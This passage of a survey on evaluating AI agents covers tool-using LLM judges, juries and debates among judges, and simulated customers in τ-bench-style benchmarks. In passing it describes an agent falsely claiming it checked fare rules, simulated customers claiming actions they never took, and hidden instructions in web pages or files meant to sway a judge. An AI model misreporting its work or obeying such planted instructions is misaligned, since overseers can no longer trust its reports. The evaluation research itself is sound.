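| Wide search (27) | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 64 |
| Deep search (156) | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 80 |
| Files (129) | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 62 |
| Postgres (100) | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 64 |
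| Slides (42) | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 | 76.1 | 67 |
| Text documents (24) | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 | 72.1 | 67 |
| Spreadsheets (38) | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 74.3 | 67 |
| Average of the subsets | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 75.1 | 67 |

Tools raised the average by 13.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 12.9 for DeepSeek, and both models improved on every subset. The paper's headline F1 of 0.72 is GPT-5-mini's score with tools. The two judges averaged about 0.75 with tools.

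These scores are less impressive next to the final column. Only four of the 13 single-turn judges score above the 67 points a judge would get by passing every run, and GPT-5-mini with tools scores only five points above it. F1 favours lenient judges because it doesn't count failed runs that are correctly rejected. Balanced accuracy does count them. With tools, balanced accuracy calculated from the published error rates rises from about 0.61 to 0.73 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.65 to 0.75 for DeepSeek. Tools therefore improve both judges, but both still make many mistakes.

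Some of those mistakes would be serious for the airline. Even with direct access to the database, DeepSeek judged 57% of the failed Postgres runs successful, and GPT-5-mini judged 35% successful. On the file tasks, DeepSeek improved only by recognising more of the successful runs. It passed about half of the failed ones with or without tools.

Shi and colleagues write that their tool-using judges consistently outperform the best single-turn judges. Their results support this only for DeepSeek, which scores 2.3 points higher overall with tools than Gemini 3 Pro does without them. Gemini 3 Pro without tools scores 2.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini with tools, and slightly higher than DeepSeek with tools on wide search, files and Postgres. DeepSeek's overall lead comes mostly from the graphical tasks. Gemini 3 Pro might do better with tools, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

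Four more models were tested with and without tools on wide search, files and slides. Scores were higher with tools in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on files fell from 69.8 to 62.7. GLM-4.7 had the largest gain, from 40 to 80 on slides. With only 42 slide runs, a few verdicts can move a score by several points, but a gain this large is unlikely to be noise.

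### Whether tools only supply missing evidence

A plausible explanation for these gains is that tools help when the record omits the fact that decides the verdict, and help little otherwise. This can be tested on benchmarks where the judge compares two written answers and has no environment to inspect. You et al. compiled results on three such benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, RM-Bench adds subtle errors and variations in style, and JudgeBench uses answers that are objectively right or wrong.

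The survey classifies the first five judges below as agentic. The last three are models trained to reason without tools before choosing. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Judge | Extra checking | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Runs code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Verification modules | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | A separate verifier for each aspect | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
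| VerifiAgent | Chooses a tool to suit the reasoning | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Calls external tools | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| RRM | None | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | None | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| Think-RM | None | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

The agentic judges have no uniform advantage. TIR-Judge leads on RM-Bench by almost ten points, but RM-R1 is one point ahead of it on JudgeBench. The other agentic judges trail all three reasoning models on both benchmarks, and on JudgeBench two of them score below the 50% expected from guessing.

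This fits the explanation, but the comparison can't confirm it because the judges use different base models and the table doesn't include the same model with and without tools. You et al. also copied the scores for TIR-Judge and the three reasoning models from earlier papers but ran the other four agentic judges themselves, so a problem in those runs would have lowered only agentic scores.

The results within AJ-Bench are more informative because the same models appear in both conditions. GPT-5-mini gained an average of 24 points on the graphical tasks but only about four on the data tasks. A record of data work shows much of what the agent did, including the text it wrote to a file, while a record of graphical work can show much less. The single-turn judge's prompt contains only the instruction and the trajectory, and the paper's example trajectory is a list of mouse coordinates and screenshot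 file names. Those coordinates don't show where an image ended up on a slide. Gemini's strong results on files and Postgres are consistent with this, since a model that interprets records well needs less help when the record is informative.

The pattern is weaker for DeepSeek, which gained about 14 points on the graphical tasks, 14 on search and nine on the data tasks. The graphical comparison also changed the prompt as well as the tools. The tool-using judge received several pages of advice, including an instruction to accept a different method if it led to the right result. Shi and colleagues attribute the length of these prompts mainly to tool definitions, but the advice could raise scores by itself. GPT-5-mini rejected two thirds of the successful slide runs without tools and 29% with the tools and the new prompt.

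Even if missing evidence explains the gain, the judge may not need a multi-turn loop to get that evidence. In the slide example, the last recorded step contained the image's final position. The evaluator could have put that step into a single-turn judge's prompt, much as Lù and colleagues gave their web judges the final page. A fair test would compare the same model under three conditions: with the trajectory alone, with the trajectory and a copy of the final state, and with tools. AJ-Bench tests the first and third. Until someone tests the second, we can't say how much of the gain comes from choosing what to inspect and how much comes from seeing the final state.

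Tools can also help when the judge already has all the evidence. The DevAI judge gained from selecting the right files, and running a calculation can reveal an error that a reader would miss. The evidence that calculation helps is mixed. On RM-Bench's mathematics questions, TIR-Judge scores 91.9 and the best reasoning model 83.9, but on JudgeBench's mathematics questions, TIR-Judge scores 71.8 and RRM 83.2. Missing evidence is therefore probably the main reason to use tools, but not the only one.

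### More effort and better tool use

More reasoning did not reliably improve the tool-using judges in AJ-Bench. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 72.4 at low effort to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without its reasoning mode and 77.1 with it. Allowing more steps helped more, especially when the limit had been very low, and the gains were largest on the slide and text-document tasks.

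The form of the evidence also affected how well the judges did. Screenshots alone worked best for text documents, and screenshots with the accessibility tree worked best for spreadsheets. For slides, adding screenshots to the tree made little difference.

The software that manages the loop can matter as much as the model. Switching from the paper's own framework to ReAct, which makes the judge write out its reasoning before each action, lowered GPT-5-mini's score on slides from 76.3 to 64.9. On wide search, its score fell from 65.9 to 51.1, which is below its score without tools. But DeepSeek's score on slides rose from 83.1 to 95.2.

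Training a judge to use its tools had a much larger effect in *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 50 Python projects and 1,258 criteria. Unlike the DevAI judge, its judge runs the software. Each criterion comes with a command to execute and the expected result. One program chooses sites for logistics centres, and a criterion requires it to draw a map with blue points for the shops and a red point for the proposed centre. The judge runs the program, inspects the image and marks the criterion as passed, partly met or failed.

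To build training data, Fu and colleagues had a large model judge software from 11 agents, then kept the 911 of 2,147 evaluations that matched human scores and used the tools efficiently. They trained a smaller model, PRDJudge, on these evaluations. On software from agents that were absent from the training data, PRDJudge matched the human scores on 92.7% of the criteria. The same small model matched 55.5% before training, and the three stronger general models compared with it matched 87% to 88%.

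Access to tools was therefore not enough for the small model. According to Fu and colleagues, the untrained version called tools far too often, and GPT-5.2 tended to run commands without first reading much of the code. PRDJudge usually explored the project before running tests. Its accuracy also depends on commands and expected results that people checked in advance, so a judge that had to devise its own tests might do much worse.

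### How tool-using judges fail

A judge can collect accurate evidence about the wrong thing. In one AJ-Bench task, an agent had to fix a neural network in which one layer expected 256 inputs instead of 512, but it changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file, spent most of its effort tracing the effects of that change, and never checked the faulty layer. A grading note naming the layer would have prevented this mistake.

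Weak retrieval can leave out the relevant passage. The search module in the DevAI study returned the three code passages that best matched the words of a requirement, and using it lowered agreement. A search method based on meaning did slightly better but was still worse than no search. Long trajectories caused a similar problem. On GPT-Pilot's runs, cutting off the beginning did not reduce agreement, but cutting off the end lowered it from 86.6% to 82.5%, probably because the last steps show the final state of the project.

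Many errors occur after the judge has found the right evidence. Shi and colleagues attribute 56% of DeepSeek's errors on the file tasks to misread tool output, 37% to faulty reasoning from correct evidence, and 7% to missing or wrong tool calls. In one case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files correctly and considered the strict reading of the instruction, but decided that the agent's looser reading was defensible.

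These percentages are rough because the categories overlap. The paper counts the neural-network case as misread output, although the judge had checked the wrong target. It lists another case as a failure to call tools, but the judge had searched for a required file, found that it did not exist and written that the agent had failed to create it. The recorded verdict was still a pass. The paper suggests that the judge ran out of tokens before giving its final answer, or that the program extracted the wrong part of its text. Either way, the fault lay in the evaluator's software, and people could have noticed it only by comparing the explanation with the verdict.

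Sometimes the environment can't be restored. If the airline's booking change failed because of a brief outage, replaying the agent's call might succeed, and the judge would find a Thursday booking that the customer never had. A saved copy of the database avoids this, but few evaluators can copy the live web. AJ-Bench leaves out searches for prices and other facts that change quickly, as well as graphical tasks whose final state varied between replays. Its results therefore provide little evidence of how well tool-using judges perform on such tasks.

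Software without a fixed interface causes a related problem. When Fu and colleagues let agents organise their programs freely, PRDJudge had to adapt its tests to each program. Fu and colleagues could not reliably tell whether a failed test meant that the program was wrong or that the judge had adapted the test badly. They recommend the version with fixed interfaces for comparing agents.

A judge can also change the evidence while inspecting it. The AJ-Bench judge can type, drag objects and press keys in the live application, so a careless action could move the image whose position it is checking. A judge that tested the booking tool by calling it in the airline's real system could change the customer's flight. Read-only access is enough for most checks in the booking example, and a disposable copy of the database would be safer for the rest. Web pages, files and messages can also contain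 hidden instructions meant to influence the judge, which is another reason to limit what its tools can do.

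## Juries and debates between judges

Another way to catch a judge's mistakes is to use several judges. A jury only counts their separate votes, while a debate lets them respond to one another and change their verdicts. The jurors can be different models or repeated samples from one model.

Neither voting nor debate gives judges evidence that the transcript lacks. If an airline booking change failed after the tool returned "OK", five judges who read only the transcript will probably all pass the run.

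### When extra votes help

The argument for juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows. Errors are independent if one judge's mistake on a run doesn't make another judge more likely to get that run wrong. Judges that read the same misleading transcript, use the same vague rubric or have similar training are unlikely to meet this condition.

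Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a beta-binomial model to calculate how much shared errors reduce the benefit of voting. It applies to repeated votes from one judge:

```
s = 1/ρ − 1
α = p·s
β = (1 − p)·s
q ~ Beta(α, β)
jury accuracy = probability that more than half of K votes are right,
                when each vote is right with probability q
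```

Here *p* is the judge's overall accuracy, *K* is the number of votes, and *q* is the chance that the judge is right about one particular run. Some runs are easier than others, so *q* varies between runs. It follows a beta distribution, and it varies more when the error correlation *ρ* is higher. If *ρ* is close to 0, *q* is about the same for every run and the errors are nearly independent. If *ρ* is close to 1, the judge is almost always right on some runs and almost always wrong on the rest, so asking it again almost always gives the same answer.

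If a judge is right 70% of the time and votes three times on each run, with independent errors, the chance that at least two votes are right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. With an error correlation of 0.7, *s* is about 0.43, *α* is 0.30 and *β* is about 0.13. The model then gives 70.4%, so the two extra votes add less than half a percentage point.

| Right votes out of three | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.7 |
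|---|---|---|
| Three | 34.3% | 60.3% |
| Two | 44.1% | 10.1% |
| One | 18.9% | 8.8% |
| None | 2.7% | 20.8% |
| Majority right | 78.4% | 70.4% |

Voting can correct an error only when the votes split. With independent errors, the three votes split on 63% of runs, and the majority is right in most of those. With correlated errors, they split on only 19%, and the majority is right in little more than half of those. On about another fifth of runs, all three votes are wrong, so no way of counting them can give the right answer. More votes would barely help, since even an unlimited number would raise accuracy only to about 71% under this model.

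### How correlated the errors are

Yang and colleagues measured these correlations in a larger comparison of successive judge models. One of their datasets, LLMBar, contains 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead a judge about which one follows the instruction better. Repeated votes had error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models, the latter close to the worked example.

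Using five votes instead of one barely improved the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge. It scored 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. Even this small gain may not come from voting. A judge that is right less than half the time should get slightly worse as votes are added, because the majority is more often wrong than right. The gain is about eight pairs, so it could be chance. The jurors also used a higher sampling temperature (a setting that makes a model's answers more varied) than the study's single judges, which may have changed their accuracy.

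Across all the juries built from one model, predictions that assumed independence missed the observed accuracy on LLMBar by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for the beta-binomial model. The comparison somewhat favours the beta-binomial model because Yang and colleagues estimated *ρ* from the same votes, but that estimate doesn't affect the large errors of the predictions that assumed independence.

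Juries that mix model families can still share errors. Those tested by Yang and colleagues also did worse than independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have. All the jurors had the same prompt, which may have contributed to the shared errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied mixed juries in more detail, with nine models from seven families. In three of the four datasets, the judges decided how short statements relate, for example whether one contradicts another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The fourth dataset was RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers.

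Kohli converts the correlations into an effective number of independent votes:

```
n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄)
```

On MNLI, the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, any number of judges would be worth at most about 2.6 votes.

| Dataset | Jury of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
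|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions in the last column allow for some items being harder than others, but use only three levels of difficulty. Using more levels would explain more of the gap, but most of it remained with ten.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors less correlated. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A jury of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and giving the more accurate judges more weight helped very little.

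The comparison slightly favours the best judge over the jury because Kohli identified that judge from the same human labels used to score it. A team without labels wouldn't know which judge to choose. On MNLI the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points less than the jury. Juries are a reasonable precaution for a team that can't test its judges, but a team with a few hundred labelled runs would probably do better to use them to find its best judge.

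Disagreement between judges can also show which verdicts need checking. In Kohli's MNLI data, the jury was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the others. An airline could send the split verdicts to a person, but it should still check a sample of the unanimous ones, since about one in eleven of those was wrong in Kohli's data.

### How a debate works

A debate could in principle correct errors that a vote cannot, because one judge can point out something the others missed. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests a protocol called Reflect-Critique-Refine, in which three judges first give separate verdicts, then criticise one another's verdicts and revise their own for up to five rounds. The debate ends early if all three agree; otherwise, the majority decides after the last round.

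Suppose three judges used this protocol to decide whether the airline's agent told the truth when it said it had checked the fare rules. The agent never opened them. In the first round, judges A and B believe the agent, while judge C notices that the record contains no tool call to open the rules. A jury would stop here and pass the agent, two votes to one.

In the next round, each judge reads the other judges' verdicts and reasons. Judge A searches the record again, finds no call and changes its verdict. Judge B keeps its verdict, so the debate continues. If B changes its verdict in the following round, the debate ends with a unanimous and correct verdict of failure. If B keeps its verdict through all five rounds, the majority vote gives the same result.

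The debate could also end with the wrong answer. If C gave way to the other two in the first exchange, all three judges would agree and the debate would stop at once. The closing rule checks only for agreement, so it can't distinguish this outcome from a correct consensus. Other protocols stop when the verdicts no longer change, or let a presiding judge settle the remaining disagreement. You et al. warn that a closing rule has to guard against agreement that suppresses useful evidence from a minority.

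Debate between judges became popular with ChatEval (Chan et al., 2023), which gives several language models different personas and has them discuss the quality of a response before they rate it. According to Yu's review *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), ChatEval's ratings correlated with human judgements about 10% to 16% better than those of a single judge. The benefit shrank when every judge had the same persona.

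Later systems gave the judges opposing roles. In CourtEval, one judge proposes a score, another attacks it, a third defends the response, and the first revises its score. Yu reports that CourtEval also beat earlier methods on summaries and dialogue. But a comparison with a single judge can't show how much the discussion contributed, because the judges in a debate also read the response several times from different points of view. A jury with the same personas and the same number of calls would be a better comparison.

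### Whether the discussion improves the verdict

Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate the LLMBar answers for up to three rounds and compared accuracy after the first round with accuracy at the end. Qwen3-1.7B gained 0.317 when paired with GLM-5.1, 0.305 with MiniMax-M2.7 and 0.289 with mimo-v2-pro, all much stronger judges. Pairs from the same family and pairs of top judges gained only 0.005 to 0.050.

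These gains are large mainly because the starting accuracy is low. When Qwen3-4B debated with GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 0.243 to 0.897, so it must have been 0.654 after the first round, close to the 0.617 that Qwen3-4B scores alone. GLM-5.1 alone scores 0.900, about one more correct answer out of 419 than the debate, so for this pair the debate was no more accurate than the stronger judge alone.

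The results could mean that the weak judge simply adopts the stronger one's answer, or that it understands and accepts good arguments. Either would produce much the same pattern, in which a weak judge gains a lot from a strong one and two similar judges gain little from each other.

Missing records make it impossible to tell these explanations apart. The program saved the verdicts from each round but not the judges' full answers, and it didn't record whether it had found a verdict in each answer. If it found none, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the judge's previous verdict in later rounds. A judge whose first answer was unreadable and whose second was a clear vote for answer B would therefore seem to have changed its verdict, even if the other judge had no influence on it. For this reason, Yang and colleagues don't treat the gains as evidence that deliberation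 works.

Better logs would rule out the parsing problem, but separating persuasion from copying would take another experiment. Researchers could show the weak judge only the strong judge's verdict in one condition, and the verdict with its reasons in another. If accuracy rose equally in both, the reasons would not be contributing to the gain. Researchers could also count how often a weak judge that started out right corrected a strong judge that started out wrong, since a debate needs some of these corrections to be more accurate than its strongest judge.

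In the *SLMJury* experiments, no debate between judges was more accurate than the best single judge. The judges had at most 14 billion parameters and decided whether answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct, with a reference answer to compare against. The best debate used three copies of Qwen3-4B at different sampling temperatures. It was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the same model alone. The best debate between different models reached 84.5%, which was 3.3 points below its strongest member alone.

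Laddha and colleagues suggest that a correct-or-incorrect verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a judge that is confident but wrong can persuade a correct one to change its answer. This would also explain why debates seem to do better on open-ended writing, where judges can identify different strengths and weaknesses. Their juries hardly helped either, as the ten three-judge juries were right between 88.82% and 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

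### Juries and debates on agent runs

Almost all of this evidence comes from single answers or short texts. No published test appears to compare a debate between judges with a single judge on human-labelled agent runs. A few studies have used juries on such runs, but most don't show what the extra votes contributed.

*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) reports the clearest result. People labelled 272 runs by agents that operate desktop software, of which 139 had succeeded. The team combined verdicts from several judge prompts and required them to be unanimous. This jury was right 89.8% of the time when it passed a run and 93.3% when it failed one. Both figures were higher than for single judges or ordinary majority voting.

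The jury probably left split runs without a verdict, since both its passes and its failures became more reliable. A rule that passed only unanimous runs and failed the rest would usually make passes more reliable but failures less so. If it did leave them out, the jury's accuracy applies only to the runs on which the judges agreed, which may be the easier ones. The team also designed the method after analysing results on the same benchmark, so it may do less well on new runs. Even so, the result supports using disagreement to find doubtful verdicts.

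Chong and colleagues took majority votes on their grading notes, and the results agreed closely with a human rater, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 for runs by a GPT-5 agent. But the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the figure. In their airline example, the judge rarely changed its answers on rereading, so voting had little to correct. They don't report the kappa for a single vote, and the benchmark GeoBenchX has a similar gap. Its panel of three judges reached 88% to 96% agreement, according to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which notes that the sample was small.

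LLM judges also seem to share errors on agent runs, although some models may share fewer. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested six judging methods with five models on 931 phone-agent runs. Some runs were misjudged by nearly every method. They examined these errors for two of the models and found that one mostly rejected good runs while the other mostly accepted bad ones. Those two models would often disagree on hard runs, so pairing them could flag many errors that prompting one model in several ways would miss. Wang, Gu and colleagues did not test such a pair as a jury.

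Debate might also work better on agent runs than on short answers. A run can contain hundreds of steps, and a judge that finds the decisive step can point the others to it, so they can check the record instead of relying on the first judge's confidence. Giving the judges different evidence could help more, for example by letting one query the airline's database while another reads the transcript. Researchers could test both ideas on the 1,302 web-agent runs that Lù and colleagues labelled, by comparing a debate with a jury of the same size and with the strongest judge alone.

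## Evaluators that converse with the agent

The judges described so far start from a finished run, but an interactive evaluator has to produce the run first. A different component often judges it, such as a script or a single-turn judge that reads the transcript afterwards. A single-turn judge used this way still has its usual weaknesses. The conversation can also go wrong before the judge sees it, for example if the simulated customer gives away information that the agent was supposed to ask for.

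### How τ-bench runs a conversation

In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues give the simulated customer an instruction that the agent never sees. In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

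The agent has the shop's policy and 15 tools for looking up and changing orders. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to discover the conflict, work out what each option would save and let Mei choose. The model playing Mei reads the agent's messages but not its tool calls. When it judges that the request has been met, it sends a stop signal that ends the conversation.

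A script then checks that the only change to the database is the return of the water bottle and that the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The run succeeds only if both checks pass.

This works only if every task has exactly one correct final state. If the instruction left out how Mei wants her refund, the simulator might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the script would fail one of them. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each retail task more than 40 times and rewriting ambiguous instructions. They acknowledge that tuning the tasks with one agent may have introduced some bias.

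Later versions give the simulated customer more to do. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, both the customer and the agent have tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). The agent might ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, and the simulator must do so on a simulated phone. Another extension, τ-trait, gives the customers different personalities and adds telehealth tasks, according to *CAST* (2026).

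The current version, τ³-bench, comes from Sierra, which developed the original. It corrects faulty tasks and adds spoken conversations and a banking domain. The banking agent must search 698 documents, and Sierra reports that a task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. The best success rate on these tasks rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% in May, according to Barres (2026), one of the benchmark's developers. In the voice tasks, a separate model decides every two seconds whether the customer should interrupt, give way or make a listening noise. Sierra reports that the best voice agent completed 67% of tasks in April 2026, up from 30% the previous August, while the best text agents completed about 85%.

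### Measuring reliability with pass^k

An airline doesn't want an agent that can change a booking only on a good day. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. If the agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and *C(c, k)* is the number of those choices that contain only successes. If the agent's true chance of success is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that all *k* runs in a given set succeed is *p^k*. The formula averages over all such sets, so its expected value is also *p^k*. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

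Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs of the booking task. There are 70 ways to choose four runs from the eight, and 15 ways to choose four from the six successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

The better-known measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For the same eight runs, pass@4 is 100%, since any four of them include at least one success. This measure suits a programmer who can test four solutions and keep one that works, but not an airline customer, who gets only one attempt.

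Pass^k also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each task has a pass^4 of 32%. An agent that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and never on the rest has a pass^4 of 75%. The second agent may be easier to deploy, because a company can find out which tasks it fails and send those to people. GPT-4o was between these extremes in 2024. It succeeded in about 61% of retail runs and had a pass^8 just under 25%, whereas a 61% chance of success on each task would have given 2%.

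The measure counts every failure against the agent, including those the simulator causes. If the simulated customer spoiled 5% of runs at random, a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of 66%. High values of *k* therefore require a very reliable simulator.

### Mistakes by simulated customers

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how often simulators break their own instructions. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer on 375 τ-bench tasks in telecom, airline, retail and banking. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria based on the customer's hidden instruction and the general rules for simulators. A second model reviewed the criteria, and Claude then applied them to the transcripts without being told which model had played the customer.

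| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate (%) | Runs in which the simulator met every criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.7 | 84.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4 | 59.9 |

Changing only the simulated customer moved the agent's success rate by 15 points, more than many gaps between competing agents. Each task ran once per simulator, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. The agent did better with Qwen3.6-35B as the customer than with Gemma 4 31B, even though Qwen broke its instructions far more often, so a high success rate didn't mean that the simulator had behaved well.

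The simulated customer's most common mistake was volunteering information too early. In one telecom run, the customer opened by giving his name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. An agent that had never learned to ask for identification could pass such a test. Volunteering information early changed the agent's success rate by only about four points on average, and in many cases the rate went up. But in successful runs where the customer did this, the agent made about one fewer tool call.

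Simulators abandoned or changed their goal much less often, but doing so was far more damaging, lowering the agent's success rate by about 51 points. Others claimed to have done things they hadn't. One simulated customer told the agent it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, and the agent still passed. The simulator broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the successful runs, so filtering out failed runs would still leave faulty conversations.

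The judge also missed some mistakes. A script found 54 telecom runs in which the customer never made a required change to the phone, and Claude had marked every criterion as passed in 23 of them. The agent may have caused some of these omissions by not asking for the change, but in 20 of the runs Claude had passed a criterion that directly concerned it. So Jain and Sandhu's fidelity figures for telecom are probably somewhat too high. Only one author checked a sample of the criteria and verdicts, so they suggest a blinded study with several human raters as the next step.

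### Simulated customers compared with real people

A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 original τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Most general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%. The simulators were more polite and more forthcoming than people. GPT-4o used polite language in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. When something went wrong, GPT-4o was also more likely to change its approach, while people complained.

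The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or users than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism, since these models were also among the least human-like on most of the other measures. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

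This is hard to fix with better prompting. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-5 mini based on the differences they had found and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates moved further from those it achieved with people.

A simulator can also be too easy on some tasks and too hard on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 retail tasks that a GPT-4o agent had completed between zero and five times in five simulated conversations. They chose the tasks so that the simulated success rate averaged 50%. The average with participants from the United States was fairly close, at 45.2%, but the differences were larger within groups of tasks. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time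 with people, and on tasks it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time.

The result for the hardest tasks is partly a selection effect. Seshadri and colleagues chose those tasks because five simulated runs had failed, and a sixth would probably have succeeded on some of them. Selection doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%. The simulated average over all retail tasks was about 68%, so repeating the simulated runs would more likely have raised the 60% than lowered it.

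The same study found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points. A benchmark with one standard simulated customer wouldn't reveal this gap. The simulator's predictions were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

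People also disagreed with the programmed check in Zhou and colleagues' study, where participants rated as successful 70.6% of the runs that the check had marked as failures. Some of these runs probably involved faulty tasks, since the study used the original τ-bench, which has known errors. But the participants saw only the conversation and couldn't tell whether the agent had changed the order in the database, so their ratings are better evidence of how the service felt than of whether the agent completed the task.

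An LLM judge's realism ratings can't replace a comparison with people. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) had GPT-4o mini rate the realism of customers in simulated and human-written conversations. It gave the simulated customers about 0.77 out of 1 and the human-written ones 0.61. The simulated conversations were longer and involved a different assistant, which may explain part of the difference, but high scores from a judge that rates human-written customers below simulated ones don't show that the simulator is realistic.

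Some evaluators avoid role-play by starting from real conversations. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 tasks built from customer support tickets at a cloud provider, and another 425 that require tools. The tasks keep the confusing messages and cluttered screenshots that real customers send. When the agent calls a tool, the benchmark returns the result recorded in the original ticket. However, a recorded customer can't answer questions that the original support worker didn't ask.

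### A simulated customer with a single-turn judge

τ-bench needs a correct final state for every task, which limits it to tasks that people have prepared carefully. ToolTurns instead uses a simulated customer to produce the conversation and a single-turn judge to score it. This allowed Gholami and colleagues to cover 2,620 problems and more than 11,000 functions from online services.

Each conversation begins with a request that leaves out essential details. For example, one customer asks when the "big game" is. The simulator knows she means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October, but reveals this only when the agent asks. After the agent answers, the simulator writes a follow-up request based on the conversation so far, and later a second one. The judge considers each of the three requests separately, reading the part of the transcript that covers it and deciding whether the agent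 fully met it.

Before the agent sees a message from the simulator, a model checks it for faults, such as repetition or ignoring what the agent just said, and rewrites it if it finds any. In a test on 1,272 messages, the model rewrote 42%. A person who compared 120 rewritten messages with their originals, without knowing which was which, preferred the rewritten version 63% of the time. Rewriting helped most when the original had ignored the agent's answer. When the only fault was a repetitive sentence pattern, the preference was too small to distinguish from chance.

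The best of the nine agents tested, Claude Opus 4.8, met 69.6% of the individual requests but met all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. The judge agreed with human labels on success with a kappa of 0.68. A second set of scores covers conversation quality, with a rubric for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. Agreement on these scores was lower, with a kappa of 0.53, even though this version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

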